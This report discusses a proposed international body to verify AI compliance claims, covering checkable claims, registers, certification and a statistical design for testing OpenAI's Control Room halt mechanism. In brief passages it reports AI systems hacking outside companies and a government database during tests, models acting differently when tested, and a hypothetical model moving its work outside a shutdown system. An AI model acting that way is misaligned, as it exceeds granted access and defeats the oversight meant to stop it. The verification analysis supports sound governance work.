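# An international body to verify AI compliance claims: standards, confidential registration, inspection and incident investigation

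## What an international verification body for AI would check

An international verification body for AI is a proposed organisation that would check whether governments' and companies' claims about their AI systems are true. Nobody had founded one by December 2026. The closest equivalents in other fields are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare a country's nuclear material with the amounts the country has declared, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which does comparable work at chemical plants. Most of what outsiders know about an AI model's safety still comes from the company that built it.

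An international verification body would check *compliance claims*, which are statements by a state or a supplier (a company that develops an AI model or provides it to others) that an AI system, site or practice meets a stated rule. Without a stated rule, as in "Our model is safe", no evidence could settle the claim. An outsider with the right access could check a statement such as "We ran the agreed biological-weapons test on this version before we released it", because it refers to a rule.

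### Verification, evaluation, certification and enforcement

People use these four words loosely, so an example helps to distinguish them. In November 2026, nine AI companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), promising to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Suppose one of the companies now says it has kept this promise.

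Evaluation means taking measurements. For example, engineers start a job on the company's chips, order a halt and time how long the job takes to stop. More often, they measure what the model can do and how it behaves under pressure.

Verification means that someone independent of the party making a claim gathers and judges evidence on whether the claim is true. The time recorded in a halt drill is part of that evidence, but a verifier would also want to know who ran the drill, whether the halt order reaches every computer the company rents, and whether the mechanism tested is the one in daily use. A claim can be false even when the evaluation behind it was flawless, for example when a company has tested one version of a model and deployed another.

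Certification comes after the evidence has been gathered. A recognised body issues a certificate that the mechanism conforms to a named standard, and customers or foreign regulators then rely on the certificate without seeing the evidence. Enforcement means imposing consequences, such as a fine or an order to withdraw a model, and a verification body may have no power to do this. IAEA inspectors, for example, cannot punish anyone. The agency's board can report a breach to the UN Security Council, and governments decide what happens next.

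### Models, computers and weights

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, so the models that fall under the term change every few months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Regulators use it as a rough stand-in for capability, because anyone who knows the computers can work it out before the model exists:

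training compute = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds of training

The European Union's AI Act classifies a model as having "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, unless its supplier shows otherwise. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that number in about 29 days.

Developers do this training in data centres, which are buildings full of chips with the power supply and cooling to run them. The largest use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide, and inspectors can visit them. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are harder to track. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and because they are stored as a file, an employee could carry them across a border on a drive, which satellites could not detect.

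A supplier cannot take back an open-weight model, one whose weights it has published for anyone to download. This is why the Paris promise covers only operations within the companies' own control. The signatories also acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a technique that anyone with the weights can use to remove a model's trained refusals.

### Two kinds of claimant

A state might make claims about activity in its territory, such as that no data centre there is training a model above the agreed limit. A supplier might make claims about its models, such as that independent evaluators tested a model before release and that its safeguards met the standard.

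The supplier's statement concerns something the company can produce on request, whereas checking the state's statement means establishing that something is absent everywhere inside its borders, including in firms that never told the government what they were doing and in the government's own military programmes. Inspectors of states therefore have to check both that what the state declared is true (correctness) and that it declared everything it had to (completeness). Completeness is much harder to check. The IAEA learned this in 1991, when its inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme partly at the same sites as its declared facilities.

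In practice, a government's claims may depend on a supplier's. An AI supplier based in California may rent chips in a Gulf state and serve customers in a hundred countries. The Gulf state can confirm details of the building and its electricity use, but it may have to rely on the supplier to say what the chips are doing. A verification body would have to collect evidence from both and check for contradictions.

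A national regulator can do much of this work within its own borders, but problems arise when another country wants to rely on its findings. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, governments agreed that each would see to the external evaluation of frontier models developed in its own country, under its own law, according to a UK government statement on safety testing. A country that only imports these models therefore depends on tests that foreign officials oversee under foreign law, using methods it may have had no part in choosing. It usually cannot compel a supplier to produce weights or records kept abroad, and the foreign regulator may have no legal right to share what it saw.

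In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent built by the American company OpenAI had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The company presumably holds the records that would best explain the episode. Some of the relevant American law is state law. That same month, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI issued a joint warning about rogue agents, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Those laws give foreign governments, such as Australia's or Kenya's, no right of inspection.

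National regulators can also have a conflict of interest. If a state makes the claim, its regulator is part of the body being checked, and if a supplier makes it, the government may badly want its national champion to pass.

Countries sometimes accept each other's verdicts. Aviation authorities long relied on the American regulator's certificates for Boeing aircraft. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the type before the United States did, and the European regulator carried out its own review before letting it fly again. Mutual recognition takes few resources and works as long as countries trust each other's regulators. The case for a separate body is strongest between countries that had little trust in each other to begin with, such as the United States and China.

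### The four functions, and who does a part of each

The work of such a body falls into four functions. For each of them somebody already does a part.

| Function | What the body would do | Who does a part of it today |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Write or recognise the rules and test methods against which to judge a claim | The standards organisations ISO and IEC publish voluntary AI standards; a network of government AI institutes works on comparable test methods |
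| Registration | Keep a confidential register of developers, frontier models and large computing sites | Suppliers must notify the European Commission of models above the compute threshold; China's internet regulator registers generative AI services offered to the public |
| Inspection | Visit sites, examine records and test models | The European Commission can demand access to models on the EU market; national institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models, mostly by agreement with the supplier |
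| Incident investigation | Establish what happened when an AI system caused serious harm, escaped its limits or came close to either | Large developers must report critical safety incidents to a California state office; the United States and China have what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents |

No international body combines standards, confidential registration, inspection and incident investigation for AI. Standards are the most international of the four, but ISO and IEC do not check whether anyone follows theirs. Registers and inspection powers are national or, in Europe, regional. Investigation hardly exists across borders, since receiving an incident report is not the same as independently finding out what caused the incident.

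Two newer organisations do not close the gap, because neither is an inspectorate. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) describes the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts began a three-year term in February 2026, and China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which launched in July with 29 signatory countries. The UN panel assesses evidence about AI's effects, and the Chinese-led organisation supports cooperation among its members.

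It is not obvious that one organisation should hold all four functions. They depend on one another, since nobody would check the register's declarations without inspections, and inspectors without a register could visit only the places they happened to know about. But aviation deliberately splits the work. A UN agency sets the standards and audits how states apply them, national authorities certify aircraft, and separate investigators look into accidents, partly so that people will talk to them without fear of the regulator. An AI body could similarly recognise the work of others and do only the remainder itself.

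### What governments asked for in autumn 2026

In their Oxford statement of October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety urged governments to require registration and third-party audits of advanced models (IDAIS, 2023). In July 2026, staff at several rival AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026). Heads of government discussed the subject that September, during the United Nations' annual gathering of leaders.

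On 21 September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page appeal. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders made three requests, each to a different audience:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
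- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

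This proposal covers only some of the four functions. It includes standards, but it leaves out registration, and it has governments share incident reports with one another without giving anyone the job of investigating them. "Enable verification" could mean several things, such as sending inspectors, accrediting private evaluators, or merely supplying agreed methods for states to check one another. In the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Stubb spoke of institutions that could set standards and monitor their verification, which does not settle the meaning.

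Press reports made the leaders' text sound firmer than it is. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (AFP, in The Jakarta Post, 2026) reported that the leaders urged "binding" measures, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they wanted a body to "verify compliance". Neither phrase is in the original. The leaders did call for "mandatory" pre-deployment testing, but they addressed that request to companies and didn't specify who would make it mandatory. The clause on thresholds similarly leaves open who would detect that a model has crossed one. Nobody can convene a meeting about a crossing until someone notices it, and a supplier that wants to avoid the meeting has a reason not to look very hard.

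The launch list has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later in the version that the Dutch government published. A state may have joined overnight, since the appeal stayed open for endorsement, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice because it had two signatories.

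According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The US and Chinese absences matter most, because companies in those two countries develop nearly all frontier models. In *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, a report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, Eriksen (2026) quoted experts who called the appeal toothless, including the professor Morten Goodwin, who said it had no real power. That is a fair description of the text, since a request to "explore" binds nobody. Still, the appeal is the first time this many governments have together named verification of frontier AI as possible work for an international institution.

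Seven weeks later, on 9 November, France gathered a different group. The French presidency published the result as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026); this report uses the Dutch title, Paris Declaration. Nine governments signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Five of them had backed the September appeal. This time companies signed too: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

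The signatories made three sets of commitments. First, they will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, and will publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format in a public repository. Second, they accept responsibility according to their role. Developers will disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and will comply with safety standards, with independent third-party evaluation and oversight by national authorities. Third, they will strengthen reporting of serious incidents, including early warning signs, and policy makers will open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

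A verification body could use all of this, but the signatories created no inspectorate. The word "verification" occurs once in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' text, in a preamble about urgent priorities. Oversight stays with national authorities, so the importing country is no better off. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Their promise to support independent evaluators applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a supplier that turned an evaluator away could still claim to have kept it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth.

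Support for a UN role is weaker than either list of signatures might suggest. On 25 November a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*. The United States and the European Union both objected, even though the president of the European Commission had signed the September appeal. The vote therefore probably reflects disagreement about the UN as a venue more than opinion on whether anyone should check the claims of AI suppliers and states.

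## Writing commitments as claims that can be checked

Most public commitments on AI safety are too vague for an inspector to check. For example, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Two people could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether OpenAI had kept this promise.

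Under the same policy, a model reaches the higher "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can devise and carry out a wholly new attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In July 2026, after an OpenAI system had hacked an outside company during testing, safety experts told Fortune that the company might already have reached that level. Outsiders could not settle the question because nobody had agreed how to measure whether a target is "well-defended" or what exactly has to stop when development halts, and because the policy leaves the decision on safeguards to OpenAI's leadership.

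### The parts of a checkable claim

A checkable claim has seven parts. The example below turns OpenAI's promise about "sufficiently minimized" risks into a claim about one risk, biological weapons. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Model M, identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights, as customers use it, with its filters on |
| Property | The model refuses, or its filters block, requests for help with the steps on an agreed list for making a biological weapon |
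| Threshold | Evaluators get working help in at most 2 of 500 attempts |
| Test | An outside team draws 500 prompts at random from the agreed set, and biologists grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them |
| Evidence to keep | Prompts, answers, grades, fingerprint and filter settings, for five years |
| Period | From release until the supplier changes the weights or filters, and six months at most |
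| Who may check | An evaluator whom the verification body has accredited and who has not worked for the supplier in the past two years |

The fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing a single number in the weights changes the code, so the fingerprint ties the test result to one version of the model. Without a stated period, a pass from March would still count in November, after several updates. The evidence rule matters because companies often delete logs after a few weeks, and an inspector who came later would have no logs to check.

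Because the claim is so precise, it covers much less than the promise did. A model could pass the test and still help someone make a chemical weapon, or a biological weapon by a route not on the list.

Mathematicians ran into a version of this problem in August 2026, when OpenAI published ten results, each with a proof that a computer could check line by line. Four weeks later experts were still arguing about one of them, because they could not agree that the formal statement meant what OpenAI took it to mean, as Louadi (2026) recounts in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes. The statements that people had to read came to only 55.6 kilobytes, but they contained 218 specially written definitions. A verification body should likewise expect that machines can do much of the testing, but that getting experts to agree on what a pass means will be slow.

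Narrow claims also have an advantage between rivals, who can agree on a small set of claims to check and withhold everything else, as the engineering firm Amodo points out in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

### Which claims are hardest to check

The easiest claim to check is that a document exists. An inspector asks for the supplier's safety framework and compares it with the copy the supplier filed earlier. A supplier might still write a document that none of its staff use.

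Checking that staff followed a procedure, such as having an outside team test a model before release, takes more work. The inspector can compare the testers' contract, the access logs and the release date, and interview the testers separately. Faking all of these consistently is difficult. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that the process of developing and deploying frontier AI can be subject to constraints that outsiders can verify and audit. Claims about process suit inspectors because work leaves evidence, but confirming that a company followed a procedure doesn't show that the procedure was good.

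Checking that a safeguard works under stated conditions requires testing the safeguard itself. The result is an estimate of how often it works, with a margin of error, and it holds only for the conditions in the claim. A filter that blocks dangerous requests in English may let them through in Swahili, or after an hour of conversation.

A claim that a capability is absent is even harder to check. One success disproves the statement "this model cannot break into a hardened network", but repeated failures do not prove it, because the evaluators may have used poor prompts, allowed too little computing time, or left out a tool that a customer will later supply. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, treats the problem as an asymmetric burden of proof for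 negative claims. The same asymmetry makes it hard to check that a state's declarations are complete.

Evaluators have two partial remedies. They can claim less, for example that "a team of six with these tools, this computing budget and four weeks did not get the model to do it". This claim describes a search, and an inspector can check how thorough the search was. Evaluators can also test an easier step that the dangerous task requires. If the model fails at that step even with expert help, it probably can't do the whole task. This second remedy worked better when models were weaker. As models pass more of the easier steps, suppliers have to base their safety claims on their safeguards instead.

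A claim that looks positive can also depend on a claim of absence. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power, for example between AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that third-party auditors verify the figures. An auditor could compare each figure with the company's records, but the percentages mean little unless the company has no unmonitored computers. Lifland identifies prohibited work on unmonitored computers as the basic way to cheat under almost any such regime.

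The hardest claim to check is that a model is safe, because no finite list of tests covers everything people might do with it. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power deal with this problem by writing a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls such documents an aspiration and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

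A verification body should therefore probably never certify that a model is "safe", but it could certify the narrower claims on which a safety case rests and state how far its auditors looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels, meant to standardise what an audit can and cannot conclude. Under the proposal, all frontier AI would meet level 1, and the most advanced developers would aim for level 2 in the near term. Auditors would also examine the developer itself, including how it uses models internally, protects information and makes safety decisions.

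### From a shared goal to a set of checks

Governments usually negotiate goals, which someone must then turn into concrete claims that can be checked. Twelve researchers from China and Western countries examine how to do this in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation, published on 24 November 2026. They then discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they regard as complementary approaches to checking these claims.

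The Chinese and US governments might both accept the goal of keeping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. The Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), reported that people involved in unofficial talks between the two countries regard preventing such misuse as "low-hanging fruit". Nobody can inspect that goal directly, but negotiators could break it into claims that each large supplier tests its models for the dangerous capability before release, that its filters block the relevant requests, and that it protects its weights from theft. They could then choose a way of checking each claim. The three names that Shih and colleagues use correspond to families of methods that other researchers have described.

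Oversight relies on people with access, such as auditors, inspectors and regulators. They could interview the team that tested the model and read its results. *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) warns that developers' self-reports do not replace this kind of outside check. People can ask follow-up questions and notice things nobody had thought to put in the claim. But they may also see secrets, and each country has to trust the other's inspectors or find neutral ones.

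Lawfare describes a mathematical proof method that lets one party run an agreed program on its private data and show the other party only the result, with evidence that it ran the right program on the right data. A supplier could use this to prove that the model it sells has the same weights as the model that passed the test, without handing over the weights. The evidence covers only the computation, so it can't show that the agreed test was a good one. The method is also still slow for very large models.

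Infrastructure means building the check into the computers or the data centre. Checking claims about what chips are doing requires this because, according to Oxford Martin AIGI, even an inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Some recent Nvidia chips have a feature called confidential computing, which already allows limited checks on less sensitive work. For the most sensitive work, governments and companies would first have to invest heavily in secure data centres.

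Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes more optimistically that many agreements appear verifiable without speculative advances in technology, and that checks on AI work in data centres could be ready within a few years of serious effort. The two positions are compatible, since equipment that nobody has built yet can still be feasible with serious effort.

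Translation also causes problems. Yuyuan Tantian notes that Chinese has one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both "safety" and "security". The two countries also sort AI risks differently. A Chinese standards committee divides them into those inherent in the technology, those from its application and those that follow from its use, while a well-known American list from MIT has seven categories, including discrimination, privacy and misuse. A treaty clause about "major risks" would therefore mean different things in its official Chinese and English versions. Negotiators can avoid much of this by writing claims about events that both sides can observe, such as a model giving a working answer to a prompt in the agreed set.

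### Certificates that other countries accept

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University, objects that safety verdicts on American companies' models rest mainly on standards that American institutions wrote for American products. Dong prefers third-party tests that others can repeat. International standards are the usual answer to this kind of complaint, and the best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001.

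ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. A company that wants a certificate hires a certifier, whose auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records. If they find that the system conforms to the standard, the company gets a certificate, normally for three years, and the auditors come back every year.

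The customer then has to trust the certifier, so a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, including how much their auditors must know about AI. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or CNAS in China, checks certifiers against such requirements. The accreditation bodies also assess one another and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent, through an arrangement that the International Accreditation Forum ran for many years. In principle, then, a hospital in Nairobi can rely on a certificate from a certifier it has never heard of. American and Chinese accreditors both take part, which makes this one of the few existing channels through which the two countries accept each other's inspection work.

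The certificate shows that a company has a conforming system for managing AI. It doesn't show what any model can do, whether the safeguards work or whether the weights are secure. The company also sets many of its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept, so a cautious supplier and a reckless one could both qualify. The certificate's stated scope may be a single product line. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned a certificate, which gave no assurance about how its models would behave. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, an episode that Taylor (2026) mentions in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*.

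In a much worse case, from medicine, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland for years audited the quality system of PIP, a French company that was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. French regulators exposed the fraud in 2010 by going to the factory and looking at what was going into the implants.

To check claims about a model, a verification body would need accredited test laboratories as well as accredited auditors. ISO/IEC 17025 is already a general standard for the competence of laboratories, but somebody would have to write the AI test methods. Some of the preparatory work is happening within individual countries, such as a California bill on standards for AI auditors that OpenAI has backed.

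### The European code and the measurement network

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a standard for models. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. A supplier that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to write a risk framework, evaluate its models, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind the code are mandatory, and the Commission's power to fine suppliers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

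Companies have begun to organise their paperwork around the code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices align with the code and with Californian law. OpenAI also says that emerging standards, including ISO 42001, inform its approach, which is a weaker claim than conformity.

As a standard for verification, the code lacks a common threshold for acceptable risk. Signatories have to state what level of risk is acceptable, but each chooses its own level. An inspector could check a supplier against that supplier's threshold, but two suppliers with very different thresholds could both comply. The AI Act also treats the code as temporary. Suppliers may rely on it until the EU has a harmonised standard, a formal technical standard that carries a legal presumption of conformity.

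Two laboratories using the same threshold may get different scores from one model because they word the instructions differently, allow different numbers of attempts or grade the answers more or less strictly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works to reduce such differences. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026). According to the UK government, Britain took over as coordinator when the members changed the network's name in December 2025.

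The network's main publication for this purpose so far is NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from July 2026 on tests that software can run and score. It includes advice on defining an evaluation's purpose and choosing tests to match, which is useful because many disputes about results are really about the purpose of the test. But the guidance is not binding, and China is not a member of the network. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of the efforts of NIST's own AI centre, and that the centre would continue to advocate for US interests there. A Chinese official would see that statement as support for Dong's complaint.

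### Tests that wear out, and who may replace them

An AI benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, may be useful for only months, whereas an aircraft's wing test is still valid after ten years. Once every new model scores 98%, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. A model can also score well from memory if the huge collection of internet text it was trained on includes the questions and answers. In 2024, researchers at the company Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public benchmark, and several models did noticeably worse on the new ones.

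Leaked test material can bias the result in either direction, depending on the claim. If a supplier claims that its model refuses dangerous requests, leaked prompts make the model look safer than it is, because the supplier can train it to refuse exactly those prompts. If the supplier claims that the model lacks a dangerous capability, leaked answers make the model look more dangerous than it is, and the supplier will object.

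Taylor, who established the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs Axiomatic AI, wants safety benchmarks to be public and interpretable. Dong prefers tests that others can repeat, which also favours openness. Openness lets outsiders find mistakes in a test, but it also makes the questions leak faster, and questions about biological weapons may themselves be dangerous. A verification body could publish the method, the scoring rule and some harmless sample questions, keep the live questions secret, and release the harmless ones after retiring them. Laboratories in several countries could each hold part of the secret set, so that no single government could give its own companies the answers.

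Somebody must then have the authority to replace the questions. ISO's members review their standards at least every five years, and national bodies vote on new drafts, which is far too slow for replacing these questions. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a quicker route for technical changes to its annexes. If the executive council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. Even so, the convention's controls on Novichok nerve agents took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the March 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England.

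It would make sense for member states to vote on the property and the threshold, since these are political choices about acceptable risk. A technical panel could replace test questions without a vote, provided that it ran the old and new sets on the same models and published how the scores compare. The panel should consult suppliers, who know the most about how their models fail, but suppliers should not get a vote because they have too much to gain from an easy test. Each claim should state which version of the test applies. Otherwise a later change to the test could put a supplier in breach of a rule that did not exist when it made the claim.

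### A worked example: stopping a model within 35 seconds

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A job is a piece of work on the company's research computers, such as training or testing a model. The statement is a good candidate for a test because it includes a number.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system behind it. Monitoring software watches the jobs, and when one has to stop, its identifier goes to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) that the delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache (a temporary store) in the permission check.

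The starting point of the 35 seconds needs fixing first. On OpenAI's page it is the decision to intervene, and in ifeng's account it is the moment when Control Room receives the order. If an engineer decides at noon and sends the order at five past, the company has failed by one definition and may have passed by the other. The end point needs care too. Blocking the model's output does not necessarily stop a program that the model has already started on another computer. A checkable version might read:

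*From 1 January to 31 March 2027, for every research job on OpenAI's registered computers that uses a model, output stops within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving a halt order, and fewer than 5% of orders fail.*

To test this, the verifier picks 59 jobs and moments at random from the whole quarter, without warning the teams involved. It sends a halt order for each and takes the stopping times from logs that OpenAI's staff cannot edit. Any job still producing output after 35 seconds counts as a failure. If all 59 stop in time, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

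The number 59 comes from a short calculation. Suppose that the true failure rate is *p*. The chance that one order works is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent orders all work is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The verifier wants so many trials that a system with an unacceptable failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing all of them:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For *p* = 0.05 the result is 58.4, so the verifier needs 59 trials. For *p* = 0.01 it is 298.1, so 299 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 trials without a failure.

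A good system can also fail this test. A system that fails only 1% of the time has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 59 trials. The parties could instead agree on a longer test that allows one failure, since 93 trials with at most one failure support the same conclusion as 59 with none. They must choose the test before they start. A company whose system has a 5% failure rate passes the 59-trial test about once in twenty attempts, so it would eventually pass if it could keep repeating the test and report only the best result.

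The result applies only to the conditions from which the verifier drew the sample. The formula assumes that every job on the list had a known chance of selection and that one trial did not affect another. Fifty-nine halts on one quiet afternoon would share the same network conditions, so they would reveal little about a night when half the network was down. Jobs missing from the list had no chance of selection. OpenAI's public services run on a different set-up, according to ifeng, so the result would not apply to ChatGPT. It also might not apply in April if the company had changed the software by then.

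OpenAI also says that model output stops if Control Room itself goes down. The verifier would have to test this claim separately, by switching Control Room off.

The halts that matter most may be the rarest. A random sample of ordinary jobs would almost never include one in which a model was trying to keep running, for example by moving its work to a computer outside Control Room's reach. The verifier could stage such cases and learn a good deal from them, but it could not use the formula to calculate a failure rate from the results, because the cases would not be a random sample of real events.

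## Registering developers, models and computing sites

An international verification body would need a register of who develops frontier models, which models exist and where the chips are, because random visits could cover only the data centres listed in it. The halt test for OpenAI's Control Room had a similar limit, since it covered only the jobs on a list. Much of the register would be confidential because it would hold facts that companies hide from competitors and governments hide from one another.

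### What the register would hold

The table sketches a register with five kinds of entry. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Entry | Public fields | Restricted fields | First due | Update due when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, country, main owners | Yearly research spending, total chip-hours used, landlords of rented chips | 30 days after the company meets a trigger | Owners or landlords change; otherwise yearly |
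| Model | Name, release date, fingerprint of released weights | Training compute, test results, internal uses, location of each copy of the weights | Two weeks after training ends, or at first internal use if earlier | The weights change, the supplier releases the model, or a copy crosses a border |
| Training run | None before the model's release | Planned compute, dates, sites, chips, starting model | 30 days before the start | The plan grows by a fifth or moves to another site |
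| Chips | National totals | Type, serial number, owner, location | When the chip leaves the factory | The owner sells, moves or scraps it |
| Site | Operator, town, power capacity | Number of chips, network layout, tenants | When the operator orders chips or a power connection | Capacity grows by a tenth or a large tenant arrives |

The entry for a training run links the other entries by listing the sites, the chips and the model from which the run starts. The body can then add up all the computing used to produce a model, even if the developer trained it in stages. The entry stays secret until the model is released because rivals would otherwise learn when to expect it. The location of each copy of the weights would be even more useful to a thief, so the register would need strong protection.

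Developers often train on other companies' chips. Anthropic, for example, rents some of its computing from Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Both the chips' owner and the developer should therefore file, so that the body can compare their accounts. The register would also have to extend well beyond the best-known companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *frontier labs dont use most ai compute*.

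Countries would also want their own registers. Buckley, Byrne and colleagues, in *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, propose linking national registers through shared identifiers and a common data format, while each jurisdiction decides which fields are mandatory and which are public. They borrow the idea from finance, where local offices issue company identifiers that work worldwide. Their proposal is mainly about openness in uses such as hiring, but the same identifiers would let a verification body recognize when a Chinese filing and a European one describe the same model.

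### The registers that already exist

The European Union has the closest thing to a register of frontier models. Under the AI Act, a supplier must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ operations in training, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, on grounds such as its capabilities or number of users. It must publish a list of the models it treats as having systemic risk, without revealing trade secrets. A separate EU energy law requires data centres of at least 500 kilowatts to report their energy use every year, but it exempts purely military sites and does not require a count of AI chips.

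China's internet regulator runs two overlapping systems. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion have had to register them within ten working days of launch, stating the type of algorithm, its field of use and the results of a self-assessment. Since August 2023, suppliers of generative AI that could have similar influence have also had to undergo a security assessment, and in practice regulators test a model's answers before the public can use it. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not the assessments. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this a "flexible and constantly evolving system" of mandatory registration and testing. The rules apply only to services offered to the public, so a developer does not have to register a model it has not released.

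The United States has no federal register of AI developers, models or computing sites. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and owners to report clusters of connected chips that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

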